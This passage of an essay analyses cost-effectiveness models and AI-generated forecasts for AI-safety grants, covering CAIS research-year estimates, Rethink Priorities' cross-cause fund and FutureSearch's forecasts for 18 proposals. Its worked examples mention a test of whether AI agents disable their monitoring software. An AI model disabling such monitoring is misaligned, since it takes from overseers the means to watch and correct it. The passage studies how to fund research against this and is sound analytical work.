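One way to avoid this problem is to estimate a project's effect on an intermediate outcome, such as the amount of safety research done, rather than on existential risk. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and field-building organisation, commissioned such models in 2023 to compare programmes that draw people into AI-safety research. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand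 inputs designed to fool them).

The modellers adjust each participant's expected research for type of researcher, ability, productivity, relevance, timing and the chance of leaving the field. They then subtract the research expected without the programme and divide by the cost. The results below include three events connected with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, or its research community.

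| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a student course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
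| Atlas, a fellowship for younger students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The top result implies that a social event produced research at $35 per year of work. The figure can be this low only because the model counts the cost of the event but not the researchers' later salaries. Even so, 150 years of research from one social is hard to believe. The result gives a funder reason to find out what attendees did next. The funder can count how many are doing safety research three years later, but cannot measure how much they reduced existential risk.

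The estimates depend heavily on judgements about relevance. The modellers also considered a hypothetical prize for work on "power aversion", identical to the Trojan competition except for a more relevant topic and $15,000 less in prize money. They estimated its benefit at 490 research years, compared with 26 for the Trojan competition. Less prize money is unlikely to attract more work, so the change of topic must explain nearly all of the increase. The relevance weights reflect the Center for AI Safety's views, and a funder with different views could reverse the ranking of two similar competitions.

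Timing is the other important input. The modellers value research 20% less for each year it is delayed, because people who enter a small field early can influence its direction. Research done eight years from now therefore counts for 0.8⁸, or 17%, of research done today. Some people think the best safety work will need more advanced AI models to study. If research became 20% more valuable each year, the same work would count for 1.2⁸, or 430%, which is 26 times as much. The choice of discount rate affects programmes for students far more than programmes for people already doing research. At very low discount rates, the undergraduate stipends rank first. The order of the three professional programmes never changes, because they all aim to influence research at about the same time.

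The unit also gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and a model built on it would leave out the influence at DeepMind that accounted for all of GovAI's value in Sempere's calculation.

As with the GovAI model, readers could check these models because their details were published. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which applies the models, searched the code for a tenfold difference in ability that the text seemed to describe, but found every ability setting equal to 1. The difference may have been stored under researcher type, which the models handle separately.

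### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies how to do the most good, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023 that includes effects in the far future. The model compares projects on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in years of healthy life per $1,000. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the result, and repeating this 150,000 times by default.

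In most of the model's runs, an existential-risk project has no effect, because humanity either would have survived without it or suffers a catastrophe despite it. In a few runs the project saves humanity, and in a few others it backfires and causes extinction. By default, the model counts only the next 1,000 years, but users can extend that period to include a future in which people settle other star systems.

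One ready-made example was an AI-alignment "megaproject" costing $8–20 billion. According to a comment on the overview by Derek Shiller, one of the model's developers, the project had a 3% chance of success and, after other adjustments, reduced existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. If that means 0.6 percentage points, the project cost roughly $130–330 million per basis point.

When the model covered a long enough period, existential-risk projects had by far the highest expected value under inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible. But 150,000 runs were too few to reliably determine whether that value was positive or negative, because the average depended on extremely rare outcomes and stabilized only after billions of runs. If an outcome that occurs once in ten million runs accounts for most of the average, 98.5% of 150,000-run batches will not include it.

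Two inputs mattered most, how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Doubling the speed of expansion multiplies the volume of space settled by eight. To see why survival time matters so much, suppose humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction in every later century, and each century survived is equally valuable. It then survives 1/*r* centuries on average, so

value of lowering today's risk by d = d / r centuries

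If later risk is 20% per century, reducing risk by one basis point today is worth 0.0005 centuries, or 18 days. If later risk is 0.1% per century, the same reduction is worth ten years, which is 200 times as much. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. The case is strongest if risk is high now but will later become very low. Rethink Priorities bases its far-future estimates on this assumption, known as the time of perils, and acknowledges that it may be false.

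Several readers of the 2023 model objected to its default inputs. One thought the model would undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another noticed that a project on natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as two on AI, and concluded that the defaults deserved very little trust. The developers agreed with that conclusion. They had hoped to offer authoritative defaults, but couldn't agree on them. Another commenter warned that many users would adopt the defaults anyway. This seems likely, since most people who need such a model don't have their own estimates of inputs such as how fast humanity will colonise the galaxy.

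### A model that now moves money

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that follows a newer version of the model, and Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reported that the first round had distributed more than $700,000. The new version rates eight philanthropic funds under several worldviews. Each worldview includes weights for different benefits and time periods, and an attitude to risk. For each type of benefit,

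score = moral weight × Σ (value in each period × weight on that period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for a worldview that cares only about humans and counts effects more than 500 years away at a tenth of their value. In the right-hand column, results above the 97.5th percentile get less and less weight, and those above the 99.9th get none.

| Fund | Ordinary expected value | Sceptical of the best results |
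|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio, biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview, nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview, frontier AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The model allocates all of a $10 million donation to Sentinel Bio when it uses ordinary expected values, and all of it to GiveWell when it applies the sceptical adjustment. Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by saying that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful, but a project can score below zero even when its most likely outcome is no effect. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is +1. Removing the best 2.5% of results eliminates the successes but keeps the harmful outcomes, so the expected value falls to about −1.

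A donor who is unsure about the adjustment could average the two scores, weighted by how plausible each approach seems. The AI fund's average turns negative once the sceptical approach gets 4% of the weight, while Sentinel Bio's stays positive until that approach gets about 96%. An AI-safety funder could spend months refining estimates of what its grants achieve and still find that the choice of adjustment decides the answer.

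Other rough inputs matter less. The launch version reduced the value of every fund outside AI by 40% because AI might disrupt their work. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities set that figure after informally asking several people. He reported that raising it to 90% gave AI safety little extra money and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, because biosecurity and nuclear work also lost value. By contrast, Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in how total extinction risk is divided among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift significant parts of the allocation. On its *Cross-Cause Fund* page, Rethink Priorities accordingly expresses less confidence in the split among those three areas than in the rest of the allocation.

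That is the part of the model most relevant to AI-safety funders, and it needs a thorough sensitivity analysis. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* promises one but doesn't yet provide it. The same page uses faulty arithmetic to defend the cost of modelling, arguing that when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake, a 0.001% improvement could justify a million-dollar model. A 0.001% improvement on $500 million is worth $5,000. For the $200 million that the model assumes, a million-dollar model pays for itself only if it improves the allocation by 0.5%. That is still a modest requirement, but the first round distributed only $700,000, so even doubling the value of its grants wouldn't cover the model's cost.

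When a reader asked how Rethink Priorities had arrived at one published input, a range of 3.6 to 22 chickens helped per dollar, Laura Duffy, one of its researchers, found that the upper figure should have been 29. Another reader worried that the team's backgrounds in animal welfare and catastrophic risk might bias its many judgement calls. Davis replied that critics could point to the specific inputs they thought were wrong. That is an advantage over informal reasoning, though few donors have time to go through them all.

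### When the ranking is better than the numbers

A score of 10³¹ is worthless as a measurement, but the model can still support a ranking. Suppose the values of projects A and B are both proportional to *K*, which stands for everything uncertain that they share, such as the size of the future. Their own contributions are *a* and *b*. Then

value of A / value of B = (K × a) / (K × b) = a / b

If the future is a thousand times smaller than assumed, the biosecurity and nuclear scores both fall by a factor of a thousand, and their ratio stays the same.

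For example, suppose a funder's best guess is that the monitoring test is worth three times as much as a training course of the same cost. The standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude for *K* and 0.3 for each project's own contribution. If these uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of 34 for either project's absolute value but only 2.7 for the ratio between them. There is then an 87% chance that the test is worth more, even though the funder is very uncertain about the value of each project.

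The funder gets this benefit only if it uses the same value of *K* for both projects in each simulated future. If it models them separately and compares the results as if they were unrelated, the test comes out ahead only 59% of the time. This could easily happen if two consultants modeled the projects independently.

A factor also cancels only if the projects share it. In Sempere's model, a second group that worked only through DeepMind would share GovAI's first three inputs, so the funder would need to compare only how much each group improved the chance of a good outcome. If the second group worked with an American company instead, the chance that AGI is built in Britain would no longer cancel. To compare GovAI with GiveWell's malaria grants, the funder would also have to estimate the size of the future, because the model counts only the grants' effects over the next century.

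The chance of doing harm also doesn't cancel out when it differs between projects. In Rethink Priorities' example, the biosecurity and nuclear funds stay within 1% of each other under both attitudes to risk. Between the same two attitudes, the AI fund goes from a tenth of the biosecurity fund's score to a loss 52 times as large. A funder comparing AI projects with this kind of model should therefore estimate each project's chance of backfiring separately, even if the funder leaves the size of the future out of the calculation.

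## AI forecasts of what a donation would change

A pathway model begins with a counterfactual effect, such as a grant raising the chance that a leading company runs a safety test from 10% to 14%. Grantmakers rarely have time to estimate such effects carefully. Hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In August 2026, FutureSearch published AI-generated estimates of this kind for 18 AI-safety proposals. The estimates cost $57 in total. FutureSearch sells the tool that produced them, so the study is partly an advertisement, but the company made all the forecasts public.

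### Eighteen proposals at three funding levels

For *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, the company FutureSearch collected proposals that were still open at the end of July 2026, with requests from $50,000 to $2.9 million. Its AI forecaster estimated how likely each project was to succeed if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. It made 54 forecasts, which cost about a dollar each. For each proposal, it ran an average of 78 web searches and read 39 pages.

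FutureSearch needed a proxy outcome that suited very different projects, so it asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. It wrote a specific version of this question for each proposal. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it asked whether two leading AI companies or government safety institutes would document using those tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch left out proposals that the question didn't suit, such as Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness.

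This outcome is better than a milestone the team controls, because someone outside the project has to find the work useful. But it still favours work whose users leave a public record. If a company privately used a Transluce tool to fix a dangerous model, that use would not count.

The forecast at $0 is the probability that a project meets its outcome if the donor gives nothing, though other funders may still pay for it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has an 81% chance of meeting its outcome if fully funded, the second highest of the 18, and a 78% chance if the donor gives nothing. The full $171,000 therefore adds only three percentage points.

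The table shows ten of the proposals, using the amounts FutureSearch listed when it shared the study on a forum. The last column is the gain divided by the amount requested.

| Proposal and outcome | Request | Chance with $0 | Chance if fully funded | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians outside the US back its campaign statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
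| Evitable: two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1,490,000 | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Token taxes: an official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses, tests or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | $2,470,000 | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Standalone world-models: a recognised safety group adopts its research | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 13 | 6.5 |
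| Understanding Trust: two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| Transluce: two companies or institutes document using its tools | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
| PauseAI US: ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

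### Gain per dollar

ControlAI, which campaigns for political action on AI risk, has the largest total gain but ranks sixth of the 18 in gain per dollar. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, ranks first by a wide margin. A donor with $1 million could fully fund ControlAI, for a gain of 31 points. For $969,000, the same donor could instead fully fund AI Safety Camp and Understanding Trust and partly fund six other proposals, including $250,000 for ControlAI, for a gain of 75 points.

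The per-dollar ranking is especially vulnerable to the optimiser's curse, because dividing by a small request magnifies any error. If the error in each estimated gain has a standard deviation of 5 points, that becomes 0.5 points per $100,000 for ControlAI and 10 for AI Safety Camp. Three of the four smallest requests take the top three places, as might happen if the forecasts were mostly noise. Rounding to whole percentages alone means AI Safety Camp's figure could be anywhere from 18 to 22. A funder should therefore shrink the per-dollar figures much more for small requests than for large ones.

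The forecasts for partial funding show how quickly the gains fall as a project receives more money.

| Proposal | First part | Gain per $100,000 | Remainder | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $250,000 for 15 points | 6.0 | $750,000 for 16 points | 2.1 |
| Transluce | $500,000 for 4 points | 0.8 | $1,460,000 for 6 points | 0.4 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $250,000 for 5 points | 2.0 | $2,220,000 for 11 points | 0.5 |

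In the forecasts, the first part of the requested money achieves more per dollar than the rest for 17 of the 18 proposals, and the same per dollar for AI Safety Camp. Diminishing returns are plausible, since a sensible team funds its most important work first. But the format of the question may explain some of the pattern. The partial amounts ranged from 10% to 40% of the request, yet they always brought between 31% and 62% of the gain. A forecaster that sees three options may give the middle one a value about halfway between the other two, much as people's estimates of programme effects changed with the width of a slider.

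A funder could test this by asking again with $500,000 as ControlAI's middle amount. If the answer is still about 54%, the shape of the curve comes from how the question is posed. The tool accepts up to 50 alternatives, according to FutureSearch's *Decision*, so a funder could also ask about many amounts at once.

### Why equal gains can have unequal value

Ranking proposals by either measure treats every percentage point as equally valuable, even though the proposals aim at different outcomes. FutureSearch warns that its table doesn't rank the proposals by merit, because the outcomes differ in importance and the amounts differ in size. The outcomes also differ in difficulty, which alone can change a project's place in the ranking.

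For ControlAI, the forecaster estimated that 120 to 130 parliamentarians had already signed in a way that would count, so the campaign needs about four more signatures a month to reach 250. The forecaster expected the first $250,000 to add 25 to 45 signatures. Suppose the final count follows a bell curve, and 35 extra signatures, the midpoint of that range, raise the chance of reaching 250 from 39% to 54%. The count then has a standard deviation of about 92, and the full $1 million adds about 74 signatures. Under these assumptions, the gain depends heavily on the target that FutureSearch happened to choose.

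| Signatures required | Chance with $0 | Chance with $1 million | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 79% | 95% | 16 |
| 250 | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| 400 | 3% | 14% | 11 |

The grant has the same effect in every row. With a target of 400, ControlAI would have ranked about eleventh in total gain instead of first. Tarbell's gain may understate the grant's value, because its outcome is already so likely that money can hardly raise the probability, even if the money pays for a lot of good journalism.

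When the outcome is a count, a funder can avoid the problem by forecasting the count itself, which the tool also allows. Under the rough model above, ControlAI's first signatures would cost about $7,000 each, and the average over the full grant would be about $13,500 per signature.

The gains also depend on the 2028 deadline. FutureSearch attributes most of GPAI Policy Lab's gain to speed, because with full funding the team would probably have usable prototypes between late 2027 and mid-2028, just in time for someone to adopt them. With a 2030 deadline, the same money might add less if the team would have finished by then anyway.

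To choose between projects, the funder still has to judge how much each outcome matters. AI Safety Camp's gain per dollar is about 6.5 times ControlAI's, so ControlAI is the better choice only if support from 250 parliamentarians is worth more than about 6.5 times as much as two adopted research outputs. Some funders would find this easy to judge, but people in Sempere's trials often gave inconsistent answers when he asked for relative values like this one.

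### When funding is evidence and when it is a cause

"If this project gets funded, will it succeed?" can be a question about how often funded projects succeed or about how much funding changes a project's chances. The answers differ because funders try to pick projects that would do well anyway. FutureSearch notes that a donation is itself evidence that a project will succeed, since the donor would not have funded one that looked likely to fail.

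Suppose half the applicants who want to build the test of whether AI agents disable their monitoring software are strong teams and half are weak. Their chances of getting a leading company to run the test are:

| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Strong team | 16% | 20% |
| Weak team | 4% | 8% |

The grant adds four points for either kind of team. Now suppose the funder recognises quality fairly well and backs 80% of the strong teams and 20% of the weak ones. Write *Y* for success and *X* for the grant. Then

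P(Y | X) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 8% = 17.6%

P(Y | no X) = 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 4% = 6.4%

Both conditional forecasts are perfectly accurate, but the gap between them is 11.2 percentage points, nearly three times the grant's effect of 4 points. If the funder treats the gap as the effect of a $150,000 grant, each point seems to cost $13,400, when it actually costs $37,500. The funder needs P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone sets X from outside instead of just observing it. Averaged over both kinds of team, that probability is 14% with the grant and 10% without it.

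FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a more dramatic example. The company used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to estimate the probability that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The estimate was 62% if the US passed a pause on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model's explanation was that Congress would probably pass a pause only after a terrible shock, which might also cause the damage. The estimates therefore don't show that a pause would make such damage almost eight times as likely.

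One way to remove the misleading part is to compare funded and unfunded projects that are otherwise similar. In the example above, the gap is four points whether the teams are strong or weak. Alexander reports that forecasting experts see a causal forecast as a combination of conditional forecasts that hold the other relevant variables fixed. Ten yes-or-no variables would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, far too many for people but feasible for an AI. The method works only if the variables include everything that influenced both the funding and the result. A grantmaker's private impression of an applicant would probably be missing.

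FutureSearch takes a much simpler approach. It tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who will decide soon, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. The company describes this approach as based on practice, not theory. It says the method needs a specific decision-maker who supplies the context, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. It thinks grantmaking meets these conditions almost by definition.

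That is too generous, because committees make many grants. A funder usually can't get money back, but it can easily reverse a rejection by accepting the same proposal next round, which makes the $0 forecast harder to interpret. The published study also didn't fully meet the condition about context, because the run included no facts about the donor, according to the company's documentation, *Forecast a Decision*.

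### How other funders' reactions enter

The forecast can depend on who the donor is, because FutureSearch's default instructions tell the forecaster to include other funders' reactions. Unlike an anonymous gift, a grant from a well-known foundation might persuade others to give. For ControlAI, one reason the forecaster gave for the gain was the signal that a $1 million donation would send to other funders.

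This is a real effect of the grant, but the funder should be careful about taking all the credit. Suppose ControlAI's $1 million attracts another $500,000 that funders would otherwise have spent on different safety projects. The 31 points then cost $1.5 million of AI-safety money, or 2.1 points per $100,000 instead of 3.1.

Other funders can also make a grant look less useful than it is. Suppose the monitoring test has a 4% chance of adoption with no money and 14% with $150,000, and there is a 60% chance that someone else pays if this funder declines. The forecast at $0 is then

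0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4% = 10%

The funder gains only four points for its $150,000. But in the 60% of cases where someone else would have paid, the grant frees the other funder's $150,000 for other projects, an average of $90,000 across all cases. If the other funder spends that money just as well, the net cost is $60,000, or $15,000 per point. If it wastes the money, the cost is $37,500 per point.

A funder can tell the tool to assume that nobody else will step in. The gain in this example would then be 10 points, which is also $15,000 per point. Running the forecasts under both assumptions would show how much each project depends on this donor, and a second run of all 18 proposals would presumably cost about another $57. Assuming only that nobody else will step in would be misleading for a project that several funders are eager to support.

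### A second AI forecaster disagreed

FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to a Claude Code agent, which runs on Anthropic's models. The agent received the same outcome, funding levels, background and instructions to reason about causes. Its forecasts for $0 in funding were sometimes very different.

| Proposal | FutureSearch at $0 | Claude Code at $0 | FutureSearch's gain from full funding |
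|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 21% | 25% | 10 points |
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% | 31 points |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% | 16 points |

Both found that recent reports from leading AI companies no longer mentioned Transluce's tools. Claude accepted ControlAI's own claim that its campaign had more than 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters, some of whom may not count under the rules. Claude also presented an evaluation of the campaign as independent, although a notice at the top disclosed that ControlAI staff were among its authors.

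FutureSearch's forecaster missed two facts that make it more likely that someone will use GPAI Policy Lab's work. Claude found that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, and that enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models had begun that month.

The disagreement about GPAI Policy Lab's baseline is larger than the gain FutureSearch expects from $2.47 million. The estimated gains could still be reliable, because a mistake about the baseline may shift the forecasts at every funding level by the same amount, but FutureSearch compared only the baselines. A funder could run two different AI systems on all the proposals and use the correlation between their estimated gains to decide how far to shrink those estimates, as it could with two human reviewers.

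FutureSearch also says that its forecaster spends little effort on warning signs that barely affect the outcome's probability. If a project's leader had misused an earlier grant but was excellent at getting politicians to sign letters, the forecast might hardly change, although most funders would want to know about the misuse. The company didn't contact the applicants, and it checked the most important claims for only three of the 18 proposals.

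### How accurate AI forecasters are now

None of the 54 forecasts can be fully scored before the end of 2028, so FutureSearch points to its record on other questions. In its own test, its system used a frozen copy of the web to forecast 2,386 questions that had already been answered. FutureSearch ranks its system first, with an average error score of 0.116, and 0.112 on the yes-or-no questions. In a related comparison, it reports a lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8. It didn't test the newest models at full effort because that would have cost over $6,000 per model.

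The best AI forecasters have done very well in independent tests. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, made by Cassi AI, was also the first to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

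Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 points in the summer. The summer lead could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. FutureSearch's bot had a high average score in the spring but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus cautions that a bot with so few answers may have been lucky.

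*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### Questions about small organisations

Success on these questions doesn't show that AI systems can forecast the results of grants. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved within about five months and often concerned well-covered subjects, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. FutureSearch's questions run for 29 months, and many concern small teams about which little is public. An experienced grantmaker may know that a project's lead engineer is about to leave, which a web search would not reveal.

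AI forecasters can also rely on other people's forecasts when a question comes from a market. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, submitted the exact market price for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in this result, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found something similar. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it, nor did the superforecasters' median. Nobody runs a market on whether two safety groups will adopt a particular research agenda, so an AI forecasting that question has no price to start from.

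Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a better test. He knew of no studies that measured the accuracy of causal forecasts.

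AI safety may also be unusually hard to forecast. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Faster progress could make politicians more willing to sign ControlAI's statements and make a research agenda obsolete before anyone adopts it.

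### Testing forecasts of a grant's effect

The 18 outcomes won't show whether the estimated gains were right, because nobody will see the same project both with and without the money. The total number that happen won't settle the question either. The forecasts imply an average total of 5.9 at $0 and 8.5 if one donor funds every proposal in full, for $15.8 million. But even if the outcomes are independent and every forecast is correct, chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 1.8.

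In a simulation, researchers can see what happens both with and without a donation. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations compete for territory and technology. The researchers save a game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the altered game continue. They can then score a forecast of what happens after the gift. They could also run the game many times with and without the gift to measure its average effect, which no grantmaker can do.

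Lee and colleagues present these interventions only as demonstrations, and a game with fixed rules is much simpler than AI policy. However, the ordinary forecasts in their study give reason for caution about long horizons. Nine AI models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. The second score is slightly worse than they would have got by always answering 50%. These models are older than the best ones now available.

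Funders could run a more relevant test on their own records. At Coefficient Giving, for example, an AI system could forecast the same milestones as the grantmakers, using only web pages from before the grant and the grant write-up with its predictions removed. The outcomes would have to date from after the model's training data ends, so that the data couldn't include them. At about $3 per question, 500 forecasts would cost roughly $1,500. If the AI's forecasts were as accurate as the grantmakers', or if averaging the two were more accurate than either, funders would have good reason to use the AI for milestone forecasts, though the test would not measure what the grants caused.

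AI forecasts are cheap enough that a small improvement in choosing grants would pay for them. In the earlier example of picking one of ten proposals for a $150,000 grant, forecasts for all ten would cost about $32, and staff time to read the rationales, at 20 minutes each, would add about $330. The forecasts would cover both costs if they raised the correlation between the funder's assessments and true value from 0.400 to about 0.403. If staff trusted the AI too much and the correlation fell to 0.38, the loss would be about $2,300.

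## Whether near-term forecasts say anything about long-term value

By the end of 2028, anyone will be able to check whether two safety groups adopted a research agenda, but the funder cares about how much that agenda lowered existential risk, which nobody will ever be able to check. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* describes two ways to address this problem. A forecaster can predict nearer events that should correlate with the distant one, or can assume that people who do well on short-term questions also do well on long-term ones. The first approach requires finding out which milestones predict the final outcome, and how well.

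### When a well-forecast proxy misleads

For Open Philanthropy's milestone forecasts, multiplying a correlation of 0.38 between forecast and milestone by one of 0.3 between milestone and value gives only about 0.11. But that multiplication assumes that the forecast is related to value only through the milestone. In general, if the forecast has a correlation of *a* with the proxy, and the proxy has a correlation of *b* with value, the correlation between forecast and value can be anywhere in the range

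ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With very accurate forecasts (*a* = 0.8) and the same weak proxy (*b* = 0.3), the correlation between forecasts and long-term value could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. It is sure to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, which with this proxy would require the forecasts to correlate with it at more than 0.95. The correlation could be negative if forecasters are mainly good at spotting teams that set modest milestones, since such teams tend to meet them but achieve little else.

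Being very selective can make matters worse. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals for public tests of AI models, all costing the same, and forecasts whether each team will publish on time.

| Kind of proposal | Number | Chance of publishing on time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repackages an existing test | 10 | 95% | 0 |
| Strong | 30 | 70% | 3 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 50% | 1 |

These forecasts are exactly right, and their correlation with value is positive, at 0.15. A random proposal is worth 1.5 on average. If the funder backs the 40 proposals with the highest forecasts, the average rises to 2.25. If it can afford only 20, the average falls back to 1.5. If it can afford only ten, the average is zero, because all ten are repackaged tests with no value.

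The bell-curve formula used earlier rules this out because it assumes the link between proxy and value is as strong at the top of the list as elsewhere. Shrinkage doesn't help, since the forecasts contain no errors to correct. Upvotes and adoption by outside groups can fail in the same way.

Applicants can also tailor their proposals to the funder's method, as Prieto feared when he brought up Goodhart's law. If 20 of the ordinary teams switch to repackaging, the average proposal is worth 1.3, but the 40 with the highest forecasts average only 0.75. The funder would do better to use the forecast as a minimum requirement, for example by dropping every proposal with less than a 60% chance of success and then asking reviewers which of the rest would be worth having if they succeeded.

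### The record of long-range forecasts

A record of long-range forecasts would help us judge whether good short-term forecasters can be trusted on distant questions. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for one on behalf of Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found very little useful evidence.

Many old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. Researchers checking a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 found two sources, but these disagreed substantially, and one had figures only for people aged 15 and older.

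Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their record hard to judge, because someone who is right half the time has done well if they were 50% confident but badly if they were 90% confident. Few studies included a simple baseline, such as the continuation of a trend, so it is hard to tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises had ever checked the results.

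He was also unsure how far a better record would apply to grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's investigators often have calibration training, which most forecasters in older studies lacked. But they write their questions in a hurry and often have no base rate to start from.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) has since provided a better record. It scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change, including through secession. The table gives Brier scores. The third column shows the score someone would get by always forecasting the share of events that actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

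| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Always giving that share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

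The nuclear specialists did well, giving an average chance of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, although they spent only about a minute on each country. Specialists in borders and secession did no better than anyone else, and the whole group's 25-year forecasts were only slightly better than the benchmark.

The nuclear result depends on just three countries, though, because India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all five positive answers to the 42 questions. The significance tests also count each country's 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts as separate evidence, although they overlap heavily. And the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", whereas AI-safety funders have to forecast a field that moves much faster.

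The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Horizon | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

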